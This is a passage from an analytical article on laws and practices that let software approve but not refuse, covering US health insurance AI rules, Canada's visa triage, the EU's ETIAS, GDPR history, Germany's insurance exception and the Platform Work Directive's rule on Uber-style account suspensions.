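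On its face, the duty about evidence applies to both approvals and denials, while the duty about review applies only to denials. A program that approved Ana's scan merely because most people with knee pain need one would be hard to reconcile with the duty about evidence, even though no clinician had to review the approval. But regulators seem unlikely to pursue a plan for approving care too readily, and patients have no reason to complain.

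Several states copied these rules. Alabama's 2026 law largely mirrors them, according to Silverboard and colleagues. It requires insurers to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group datasets or discriminate, and that they monitor its accuracy. In 2024, federal officials proposed rules on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not adopt them.

Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, often pays private managed care companies to run its coverage. The federal regulations for those companies require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services. This wording avoids the loophole in California's older rule for staff, because a program is not an individual. The regulations do not mention AI, and nobody seems to have written this requirement with AI in mind, but it works much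 like an approve-only rule.

States can add requirements through their contracts with Medicaid managed care companies, for example by making them disclose their use of AI. The commission that advises Congress on Medicaid has drafted recommendations on automation in prior authorization. Washington State's new law leaves out Medicaid managed care, but legislators wrote that they intended to include it "as soon as feasible".

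### What insurers report and promise

State insurance commissioners surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states through their national association, and 84 percent reported using AI or machine learning. KFF lists utilization management, disease management programs and prior authorization among the uses. The 84 percent would include both an insurer that used AI only to find patients for a diabetes program and one whose software approved most of its requests, so the survey figure doesn't show how many insurers automate approvals, or whether any automate denials. Endreson told Minnesota legislators that a licensed provider makes every adverse determination for his members, as state law already required.

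The industry's 2025 pledge to give at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time in 2027 is more specific. The pledge is voluntary, and as of December 2026 nobody can check the result because the deadline hasn't arrived. But it sets a target for fast approvals, which none of the eight state laws does.

The earlier example of 1,000 requests shows how the target might work if all the requests are electronic and complete and only the software answers in real time. If the software approves a share *a* of requests and people refuse a share *r* of the rest, the real-time share of all approvals is *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)). On the original setting, the software gives 700 of the 880 approvals, or just under 80 percent. Its share rises to 91 percent on the relaxed setting and falls to 59 percent on the strict one, so an insurer that made its software much stricter would miss the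 target.

The same formula gives insurers an incentive to refuse requests. An insurer on the strict setting approves 500 requests automatically and refers 500 to reviewers. If the reviewers refused 375 of those instead of 150, they would approve only 125, and the software's 500 approvals would make up exactly 80 percent of all approvals, enough to meet the target. There is no sign that any insurer plans to do this, but a target based on the share of all requests approved in real time would remove the incentive.

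### Employers that pay for care themselves

State laws may not help Ana if she gets her coverage through work. Some employers buy insurance, while others pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in the second kind of plan, called self-funded. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, exempts private employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance laws, and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review too. Ana might therefore lack the protection of her state's law even if a neighbor with the same insurer has it.

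ERISA also requires a "full and fair" review, but federal officials have not explained what that means when a plan uses AI. Employers must also act in their workers' interest and monitor the companies they hire. These duties have done little for patients, since workers have so far failed to win lawsuits against employers for breaching them when running health plans.

Illinois tries to reach some workers in self-funded plans through its registration section, which exempts the plans themselves but covers the companies that conduct utilization review for them. A court might well find that ERISA overrides this provision too. Even then, a company that reviews requests for both self-funded and insured plans may prefer to use one process for everybody. Workers in self-funded plans would then benefit, though they would have no legal right to that process.

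### Federal preemption

Congress could also override the state laws directly, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget law. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In 2026, his administration published a legislative framework asking Congress to replace "cumbersome" state AI laws with national standards. The framework would preserve states' power to enforce general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. KFF concluded in May 2026 that it was still unclear whether the federal government could preempt state consumer protections in this area. Silverboard and colleagues noted the same month that Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in health care.

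Supporters of the state laws have prepared for this argument. The Minnesota Medical Association told legislators in a lobbying sheet, *Ensure Physician Involvement in Utilization Review Denials*, that its proposal did not conflict with the executive order.

How much patients would lose from preemption depends on how each state worded its law. A federal statute aimed at AI regulation would most clearly threaten provisions that name AI, such as Nebraska's sole-basis rule and the restrictions in Texas. It would be harder to apply to Arizona's law, which requires a medical director to use independent judgment and never mentions software, or to North Dakota's, which reserves refusals for physicians and pharmacists. Nebraska's physician requirement also has some protection because legislators put it in a separate section and included a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of a law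 in force if a court strikes down one part. If the sole-basis rule were struck down, a Nebraska physician would still have to make any refusal but could rely entirely on the software's recommendation.

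## How do visa and travel systems use the rule, and who is left out of automatic approval?

Most of the American insurance laws seem to let software recommend a refusal, as long as a person makes the decision. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), is stricter with its own software. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse one.

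The department appears to have set this limit itself. It cites a section of Canada's immigration act that permits automated systems to make decisions, and describes its use of them as "by and large facilitative". If that is the whole legal basis, a future minister could probably drop the limit without asking Parliament to change the act.

### One application, step by step

Mei, a hypothetical retiree in Chengdu, applies online for a visitor visa, officially a temporary resident visa, to visit her daughter in Toronto. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) must decide whether she is eligible and whether she is admissible. She is eligible if she meets the requirements for the visa, which include being likely to leave when her stay ends. She is admissible if Canada has no security, criminal, medical or financial reason to keep her out. Software may find her eligible, but it may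 not find her ineligible or decide whether she is admissible.

Nalbandian (2021) interviewed public servants for *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, which describes how the system sorts applications. The system first applies rules written by experienced visa officers to pick out files that need human review, such as those with signs of a criminal record or those from children who are travelling alone and need a consent letter. An officer then handles these files in the ordinary way.

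A second set of rules, which IRCC produced with machine learning, sorts the remaining files into three tiers. If Mei's file is in Tier 1, the simplest, the software approves her eligibility and no officer has to review that part. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer decides whether she is eligible.

Whatever the tier, an officer then checks whether Mei is admissible and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the software's finding that she is eligible.

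The machine-learned rules form a decision tree, a series of either-or questions about the applicant. IRCC built the rules with a program that tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those that had reliably led to the same outcome in past cases. This account comes from Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on records released under Canada's access-to-information law. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the system cannot change its own rules, and staff review them before use. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

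Visitor visa processing is therefore approve-only at just one stage, because an officer has to sign the grants as well as the refusals. Canada applies the rule through to final approval for the electronic travel authorization, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before they fly there. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists it as one of two programs in which software can decide both eligibility and admissibility and give final approval in some cases. The other is a temporary measure for people fleeing Ukraine.

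### What IRCC has measured

IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020) describes a pilot that began in 2018 with online visitor applications from China. IRCC added India the same year. The system had sorted more than a million files by the time IRCC (2022) extended it to every visitor visa application from outside Canada. In October 2022, IRCC (2022) announced the same design for visitor records, which let people stay longer. The department also uses the design for spouses and some work permits. In November 2025, it published details of a similar tool for students who want to extend their permits, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025).

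IRCC most often says that officers and software together assess routine files 87 percent faster. *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), an IRCC briefing for a parliamentary committee, makes clear that this figure covers only eligibility. If it means 87 percent less time, a ten-minute eligibility review would take a little over a minute. Mei would not get her visa 87 percent sooner, because her file would still have to wait for the admissibility check. IRCC promises only that "some applicants" will hear sooner.

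Nalbandian reports that the department also checks the software by giving officers 10 percent of Tier 1 files every day for full review, without telling them that the software has already found the applicants eligible. From the launch until February 2020, the officers agreed with the software 99 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the software made few wrongful grants, at least by the officers' standards. But the test uses only files that the software approved, so it cannot show how many people in Tiers 2 and 3 should have been in Tier 1.

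IRCC counts the files in each tier daily, but it does not appear to have published the share it approves automatically. Without that share, outsiders cannot judge the system's effect, as with EviCore's movable cutoff. The closest IRCC comes to a figure is saying that officers still approve most visitor record applications that the software does not classify as routine.

IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse a file. In its assessment of another tool, IRCC (2023) noted that the user manual describes the groups into which the software sorts files as administrative, with no guidance on how risky an applicant is.

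### Europe's version

The European Union has written a purer approve-only rule into law but has not yet used it. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen people who can visit most of Europe without a visa, such as Americans and Britons. They will apply online before they travel and pay €20. Under Article 21 (*Results of the automated processing*) of the law that created ETIAS, the central computer checks each application against several databases and other criteria. If it finds no match, or "hit", it issues the authorization by itself. Csatlós (2024), in *Prospective implementation of ai for enhancing European (in)security*, writes that most travelers should get an answer within seconds.

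If there is a hit, staff at the EU's border agency, Frontex, first check whether the record concerns the applicant. If it does, or if they are still unsure who the applicant is, the file goes to a national unit in a member country. The file also goes to a national unit if the applicant answers yes to one of the background questions on the form, even if there is no other hit.

Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) sets out what the national unit must do next, and the official's discretion depends on the kind of hit. If a European police and border database lists the passport as lost or stolen, or contains an alert that bars the traveler from entry, the unit must refuse. An official makes that refusal and can still catch a mistake in identity, but has no power to overlook the alert. A traveler with a good explanation for an old alert would have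 to get it removed.

For most other hits, the unit must assess the risk and may decide either way. The law is strictest about "specific risk indicators", which are profiles of people who may pose a security, migration or epidemic risk. Officials may never decide automatically based on such a hit and must assess every applicant individually. The file must record who made the assessment and why.

This extra caution is justified because, as Csatlós points out, the indicators come from observations about groups of travelers and need not concern anything the applicant has done. A traveler could get a hit because other people of a similar age and nationality overstayed. Such a suspicion is difficult to answer, and Csatlós argues that a refused traveler can contest it only if the official reveals something about the profile.

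As of mid-October 2026, nobody could apply for an ETIAS permit. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) attributed the delay to the Entry/Exit System, a new register of border crossings, and warned that any site selling an ETIAS permit was a fraud. *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) described a launch in 2026 as unlikely. There are therefore no results yet on how many travelers will get a hit or how national units will treat them.

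### How a referral changes the odds

To see whether a system that never refuses anybody can still leave some people worse off, suppose that 1,000 people apply for a visa and 800 qualify. The software approves 600 applicants and refers the other 400 to officers. Of those approved, 594 qualify, which matches the 99 percent agreement in IRCC's daily check.

| | Applicants | Number who qualify | Share who qualify |
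|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Software refers | 400 | 206 | 51.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

An officer who knows nothing about an applicant should estimate an 80 percent chance that she qualifies. If the officer then learns that the software referred her, the estimate should fall to 51.5 percent. The lower estimate is accurate and involves no prejudice, because the software has already approved most of the easy cases and the applicants who remain are less likely to qualify.

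The same calculation can be done in odds. An applicant's initial odds of qualifying are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. The software refers about 26 percent of the people who qualify (206 of 800) and 97 percent of those who don't (194 of 200). Dividing the first share by the second gives about 0.27. Multiplying the initial odds by that ratio gives the odds that a referred applicant qualifies, which are about 1.06 to 1, or a probability of 51.5 percent.

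Suppose the software referred Mei's file to an officer because she has never been to Canada. The officer sees that she also has a pension, owns her apartment and has a husband who is staying at home. After weighing all of this, including the lack of an earlier visit, the officer puts the odds that she qualifies at 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

If the officer then marks Mei down again because the software referred her, the odds fall to about 0.8 to 1, or 44 percent. This turns a probable approval into a probable refusal, even though the officer learned nothing new from the referral. The software referred Mei because she had never visited Canada, which the officer had already taken into account.

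If *F* stands for all the facts that the software used, and the officer has weighed them properly, then the referral does not change the probability that the applicant qualifies: P(qualifies | *F*, referral) = P(qualifies | *F*). The referral adds something only if it reflects information that the officer lacks, such as a match with a database of stolen passports. A risk indicator is a harder case, because the officer may learn from it how often people with a certain combination of traits overstay. The officer should use it to decide how much weight those traits deserve, but should not count the traits and the indicator as two separate warnings.

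IRCC's training is therefore correct for an officer who has read Mei's file, because the software's failure to approve her gives that officer no further reason to refuse her. It is less realistic for an officer in a hurry, because someone who has only skimmed the file may well rely on knowing that files like hers often fail. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each application.

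The daily check helps a little here, perhaps by accident, because an officer with a full file to review can no longer be sure that the software did not approve it. If IRCC sends officers 60 of the 600 approvable files along with the 400 referrals, about 265 of those 460 applicants qualify, or 58 percent.

The department also withholds the software's analysis from officers. But it sorts the remaining files by complexity and assigns them to officers with suitable experience, so an officer who keeps getting difficult files can probably guess why. ETIAS instead gives the national unit access to every hit. The official needs the hits to investigate, but seeing them also makes it easier to count the same fact twice.

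### Who gets referred

The software does not refer the 206 qualified people at random. One group that IRCC says it can treat as routine is certain applicants whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years. Neither Mei nor someone whom an officer wrongly refused five years ago can belong to that group, so an old mistake can make the next application harder too.

Suppose half of the 800 qualified applicants have visited before. The software approves 90 percent of the returning visitors and 58.5 percent of the first-time visitors. Officers review the rest and wrongly refuse 10 percent of those in each group.

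| | Returning visitors | First-time visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Software approves | 360 | 234 |
| Software refers | 40 | 166 |
| Officers wrongly refuse | 4 | about 17 |

The officers treat everyone alike, but first-time visitors receive about four times as many wrongful refusals and more often have to wait for a full review.

First-time visitors may still be better off than they were without the software. If officers had reviewed every file and made mistakes at the same rate, they would have wrongly refused 40 people in each group. Both groups gain from automatic approval, but returning visitors gain more. First-time visitors as a group would lose only if officers became so much harsher that they wrongly refused more than about 24 percent of the qualified people referred to them. Counting facts twice could make officers harsher, though nobody seems to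 have measured whether it does.

Nationality has also affected who could get automatic approval. IRCC began with China and India because most applications came from there and the data was plentiful and well structured. For almost four years, a visitor from Nigeria or Brazil could not get automatic approval, however simple the file was. Canada's electronic authorization and ETIAS also mostly exclude people who need a visa. Someone from a country on the EU's visa list can't get an answer from ETIAS in seconds, because EU law decides by nationality who must apply for a visa instead.

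The training data could cause a less visible problem. If officers approved a group less often in the past, a program that learns from their decisions will find fewer patterns in that group that reliably lead to approval. It would then refer more of the group's qualified members, even if it never used nationality or race. Canada has reason to worry about this. New Canadian Media reports that a parliamentary committee examined in 2022 why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27 percent among French-speaking Africans, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. That finding concerns study permits, so it does not show that the visitor visa software has the same fault.

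IRCC has several safeguards against this problem. Lawyers, policy experts and migration officers review the rules, and the department says in *Using technology responsibly* that it monitors its tools for unintended effects on groups that the Canadian constitution protects. For study permit extensions, it also plans to compare the software's error rates between groups. If it counts only wrongful grants as errors, the comparison will miss the problem, just as the daily check does.

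A better test would take the people IRCC eventually approved and compare how many in each group the software had referred. The department already has the data, since it knows each file's tier and the officer's decision.

If the software fails to recognize a routine case, the application goes to an officer, who may wrongly refuse it. Immigration News Canada overlooks this risk when it argues that the applicant might face a delay but not an unjust refusal. The delay matters too, since students already wait an average of 162 days for a permit extension.

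Software also helps choose who faces extra checks. Since 2023, IRCC has used a program to find patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud, and it uses those patterns to pick applications for verification. The government told Parliament, in an answer on openparliament.ca, that officers never see the patterns, only the results of the checks. This protects an honest applicant from an officer who would treat a flag as proof. But if checks uncover a disqualifying problem in 5 percent of the files checked from every group, a group that IRCC checks twice as often will be refused for that reason at twice the rate.

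### What applicants see

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's official account of the visitor visa system with what applicants write about it. The University of Toronto team read the department's published impact assessment and a review by Canada's National Research Council. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to group them by subject.

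According to the official documents, reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency and suggested that IRCC also try more complex models. The department kept the tree because people can explain it. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on people's rights as "little to no", partly because the software only approves applications.

Applicants on Reddit were mostly guessing. They asked how much money in the bank was enough, or whether an American visa would speed up an application. One said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient finances, although the friend had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but IRCC had already refused them once.

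Das and colleagues conclude that IRCC's transparency helps auditors more than applicants. This is well supported, because applicants can learn from the documents that IRCC uses a decision tree but not which questions the tree contains. Das and colleagues also argue that the system mainly speeds up cases that were already easy. This follows from the design, but the study did not measure waiting times.

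The study also cannot show that the software leads to more refusals. Only about 5 percent of the posts, or roughly 160, specifically concerned visitor visas. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and those who are approved quickly have less reason to post. Applicants also cannot tell whether the software referred them, and an officer might have refused the transit visa in the same way in 2015.

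The "little to no" rating is still hard to defend. It makes sense for people the software approves, but the software also decides who has to wait for a full review, and a delay of several months could keep the pregnant woman's parents from arriving in time.

IRCC told New Canadian Media that its officers assess every application fairly "regardless of country of origin", and that its tools work under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions. However, the department says on its website that some tools do make decisions "to approve all or part of the application". IRCC also said that refused applicants get written reasons and may ask for reconsideration.

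Those remedies apply to the refusal, not to the sorting before it. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them, and that the records they can obtain do not plainly show whether it played a role. A refused applicant can go to the Federal Court, but a general objection to the software is unlikely to succeed. Meurrens Law reports that in *Luk v. Canada* (2024), the court held that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair.

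According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has yet examined whether the triage system produces uneven results between groups. Outsiders could hardly conduct one while IRCC discloses neither the rules nor the number of automatic approvals.

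## Where else may software grant but not refuse?

The European Commission described an approve-only rule for bank loans in 1992, decades before any American state restricted AI in health insurance. It was drafting Europe's first general law on personal data, and one article covered decisions that computers make about people. The Commission explained that a bank could approve a loan based on an automatic score alone. If the score was too low, the bank had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Bygrave (2000) quotes the passage in a footnote to *Minding the machine*.

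Legislators weakened the distinction between granting and refusing in the final law and dropped it from the law that replaced that one. But German insurance law still makes the distinction, and a 2024 directive on platform work (work that people get through apps such as Uber) applies a similar rule to people who could lose their accounts.

### From the first drafts to the 1995 directive

Bygrave traces the European rules to a 1978 French law, which treated favorable and unfavorable decisions alike. Judges could not use an automatic profile when assessing someone's conduct. Government offices and companies could use one but could not base the decision solely on it. This second rule was a sole-basis rule like Nebraska's, except that it also covered approvals.

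The Commission's first proposal, in 1990, took the same approach. The Commission wanted people to take part in decisions that mattered to them, and feared that institutions would judge them by their "data shadow" instead. In 1992 it narrowed the proposal to decisions "adversely affecting" a person. It also warned that officials might give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective. Neither argument justifies treating refusals differently. Applicants take no more part in a decision when software approves them than when it refuses them, and officials can trust a high score too much as easily as a low one.

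The European Union (1995) dropped the word "adversely" from the final directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated evaluation of matters such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It made an exception for contracts, where software could decide alone if the person's request "has been satisfied" or if suitable measures, such as a chance to put their point of view, protected their interests.

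Because of that "or", the directive was not quite an approve-only rule. A bank could let software grant loans without any safeguard, and could also let it refuse them if applicants had a way to respond. Bygrave argues that the people responsible for the decision had to consider the response before the decision became final. But if an applicant didn't respond, the bank could apparently refuse her without anyone reading her file. Governments could also authorize either kind of automated decision by law, as long as the law contained safeguards.

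According to Bygrave, Belgium prohibited these automated decisions, while Norway only gave people a right to object to them, so protection there could depend on the applicant objecting.

A review that happens only on request can protect far fewer people than one that happens before every refusal. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests for a scan, the software referred 300 to people, who approved 180. Suppose the software refused those 300 instead, and patients could ask for a person to look again. If they asked as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, 11.5 percent of the time, people would review about 35 requests. At the same approval rate, about 21 patients would get their scan instead of 180. The real gap would probably be smaller, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to ask and an insurer might not refuse every doubtful request. But most of the 180 would still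 get their scan only if they knew they could ask for a review and did so.

### What counted as an automated decision

The 1995 right covered only decisions that evaluated something about the person. In Bygrave's example, the right did not apply when a bank's computer refused to pay out cash because the account was empty, since the computer had only compared two numbers. It did apply if the computer refused because of the customer's payment history. American insurance laws draw a similar line between exclusions and medical necessity. Both distinctions probably exist because lawmakers worry less about software that applies a fixed limit than about software that judges a person.

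It is sometimes unclear whether the right applies, as when a pension office lets software refuse an application because of the applicant's income and assets. Each figure is neutral by itself, but Bygrave thought the two together gave a rudimentary picture of the person, and that there were solid grounds for applying the right.

On Bygrave's reading of the directive, a decision was still based "solely" on automated processing if an official signed the computer's result without actively assessing it, so a bank could not avoid the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the computer produced. The Commission had given a similar example in 1992, of an employer who rejects a job applicant only because of a computerized psychological test.

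However, winning an objection might not change much. The company had to critically review the criteria behind the decision, but did not have to change them or add others. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any one of its conditions was missing.

### When an approval does harm

The exception for satisfied requests was based on the assumption that people who get what they ask for have nothing to complain about, which Bygrave calls fallacious. He imagines someone who asks a bank's automated service what she can borrow and is pleased with the loan it offers. But the service has ignored details of her life that would have qualified her for a larger loan on better terms.

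Suppose the software offers her €10,000 for a year at 9 percent, and a loan officer would have offered the same sum at 7 percent. She pays €900 in interest instead of €700. An approve-only rule doesn't help her, because the software approved the loan. She is also unlikely to ask for a review, because she doesn't know that the software made a mistake.

This problem arises wherever the answer is an amount rather than a yes or no. California's ban on letting software "modify" care deals with part of it, because a doctor can compare what the insurer approved with what she requested. The borrower has no request to compare against if she let the bank propose the terms. A rule could require the bank to disclose its best terms and why she did not get them, which would cost much less than having staff review every approval.

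Bygrave's other example is a job applicant who is hired on the basis of psychometric testing alone. She may find the test demeaning, or the test may miss that she was qualified for a better position. The complaint about the missed position resembles the borrower's. The complaint that the test is demeaning is a weaker objection to treating refusals differently, because an employer who had staff review every rejection could still make everyone take the test.

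### What the GDPR changed and Germany kept

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, does not distinguish between granting and refusing a request. Its Article 22 covers any solely automated decision that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

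Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* explains that for decisions based on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. The law firm notes that the 1995 directive did not require this when the company granted the request, and that the GDPR dropped this exemption.

Read literally, the GDPR therefore requires a bank that approves a loan by software to let the borrower contest the approval. This costs the bank almost nothing, because hardly anyone will contest an approval, though the borrower with the 9 percent loan might if she learned of the mistake. The requirement that an automatic decision be "necessary" could cause banks more trouble. Under the 1995 directive, software could approve a loan simply because the decision was part of making a contract. Under the GDPR, a bank whose staff could easily read the applications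 may struggle to show that an automatic decision is necessary, and may have to ask applicants for consent.

Germany restored the old exemption for insurance in section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act. According to the English text in activeMind.legal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, the right in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision about services under an insurance contract if the insurer "fulfilled" the person's request. An insurer can therefore let software pay a claim in full without meeting the GDPR's conditions on necessity or consent.

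The German wording may matter most to people who have no contract with the insurer. Suppose a driver damages a cyclist's bicycle, and the cyclist claims from the driver's insurer. The GDPR's contract exception doesn't apply, because it covers only a contract between the company and the person the decision is about. But the insurer is providing a service under the driver's policy, so section 37 seems to let its software pay the cyclist automatically.

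Section 37 of the German law also allows some automatic reductions. If binding rules set the fees for a treatment, software may apply them even when the patient does not get the full amount. For example, if a doctor charged €150 for a treatment with a binding maximum of €100, the patient could automatically receive €100. When the insurer pays less than the full amount, it must protect the patient's interests, at least by letting her ask for a person to intervene.

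The table compares how these texts treat the two kinds of decision. It covers the main rule for contracts, or for accounts in platform work.

| Text | Software grants | Software refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 draft | Right to avoid a solely automated decision | Same right |
| 1992 draft | Allowed | Allowed only with safeguards, such as study by a person |
| 1995 directive | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards, such as a chance to respond |
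| GDPR | Allowed if necessary or with consent, with human intervention on request | Same conditions |
| German insurance exception | Allowed if the insurer fulfills the request | Allowed under binding fee rules, with human intervention on request |
| Platform Work Directive | Not restricted by the rule on accounts | A person must decide to restrict, suspend or terminate |

### Uber's automatic suspensions

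The text of the GDPR treats approvals and refusals alike, but people have far more reason to complain about refusals. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automatic decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, reports that only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A French human rights group took the complaints to the French regulator, and the Dutch authority handled them because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for low customer ratings or suspected fraud, such as taking detours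 to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete.

The authority also found that the software permanently deactivated some drivers with persistently low ratings. Stanciuc reports that Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation and that its temporary suspensions were usually brief. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. The European Data Protection Board notes that Uber has stopped the practices the authority objected to.

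Uber's point about brief suspensions matters under the GDPR because Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If software locks a driver out for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon, the effect may be too small to qualify. The authority answered that a driver without an account loses income, which is hard to dispute for suspensions that last a day or a week.

### A person must suspend the account

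Article 10(5) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires "a human being" to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The rule covers suspensions of any length, and a platform cannot satisfy it by offering a human review afterwards. It protects self-employed people as well as employees.

Article 10(5) does not stop software from opening an account, lifting a suspension or offering someone more work. In that respect the directive resembles the approve-only laws on health insurance. But it protects applicants less than existing workers. The directive's article on forbidden data expressly applies from the start of recruitment, while Article 10(5) refers only to people who already perform platform work. A platform could therefore probably let software reject a new applicant without breaking the directive,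 although the GDPR would still apply.

If a driver in Milan makes a detour around roadworks and the platform's software flags the trip as possible fraud, the software may pass the flag to an employee. It probably may also recommend a suspension, since the directive repeatedly refers to automated systems that "support" decisions. The employee then decides whether to suspend him. Many American insurance laws allow only a physician to refuse care, but the directive requires no particular qualification of the employee and does not specify what evidence she must look at.

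If she suspends Karim, the platform must give him written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. It must also name a contact person with whom he can discuss the facts. He can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the suspension infringed his rights, the platform must correct the decision or, if that is not possible, compensate him.

The platform must make that correction within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", but the text does not make clear which decision. If it means the original suspension, and Karim asks for a review on the tenth day, the platform must correct its mistake by day 14 but has until day 24 to reply to him. The drafters may have meant the decision on the review.

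Article 11 also, oddly, requires reasons for suspensions "taken or supported by" an automated system, although Article 10(5) forbids an automated system to make that decision. The most likely explanation is that the drafters reused a standard phrase. A platform would struggle to argue that Article 11 implicitly permits automated suspensions.

Some self-employed drivers may also lack the right to reasons and review. Article 11 excludes people who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which could include a driver who sells rides to passengers through an app. Article 10(5) has no such exclusion, so a human would still have to make any decision to suspend the driver, but the driver might not be entitled to an explanation.

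The directive protects the people who supervise the software more than most American insurance laws do. Platforms must employ enough of them to oversee and evaluate automated decisions, and must give them the training and authority to override those decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. If the employee who handles Karim's case counts as one of these supervisors, she can reject the software's flags without risking her job. But the protection covers staff responsible for "oversight and evaluation", and a platform might argue that she only processes suspensions.

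### What the rule leaves to software

Platforms make many decisions that hurt workers without closing their accounts. Software can lower the pay for a delivery or offer the best shifts to somebody else. It might even refuse to pay for a delivery, though losing a €6 payment is much less harmful than losing an account. The directive requires written reasons for a refusal to pay, but Article 10(5) does not list it among the decisions reserved for people.

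Access to shifts is a closer case. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system had reduced workers' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were sick or on strike. A worker who can no longer book good shifts has arguably suffered a restriction, or something equally harmful, so a person would have to make that decision. If the software only moves her from first choice of shifts to third, the platform has a better argument that the rule does not apply.

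Mistaken deactivations seem common where software can deactivate workers freely. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures suggest that algorithms had wrongly deactivated up to one in six of the workers surveyed. The figures rely on workers' own reports, and some workers the companies never cleared may also have done nothing wrong.

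Having a person make the decision would not necessarily prevent all of these mistakes. A company may clear a driver because he later sends a photo of the roadworks or a message from the passenger. The employee who first looks at the flag does not have that evidence, and the directive does not require her to hear from the driver before suspending him. She may catch an obvious software error, but Karim's detour could look just as suspicious to her. A short hearing before any non-urgent suspension would probably help him more than having an employee sign off on it.

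Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver is drunk, software may not suspend him while the platform finds someone to read the report. A large company can keep staff on duty all night, but a small one may find this expensive. The same rule applies to a suspected €5 fraud and a danger to passengers, though only the second gives the platform a good reason to act within seconds.

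### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on a count by the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

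A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries, not including Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. France was preparing a draft, but its labor minister had admitted that it would be late. On September 25, the chamber that represents Germany's states asked the federal government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

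The delay probably has little to do with the rule on suspensions. The directive also presumes that people are employees when a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. This could give many of the roughly 43 million people who work through apps in the EU a claim to a minimum wage and sick pay, so it affects far more money than the suspension rule does. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that other countries plan to weaken existing labor laws. Governments are not allowed to use the directive as a reason to reduce the protection that platform workers already have.

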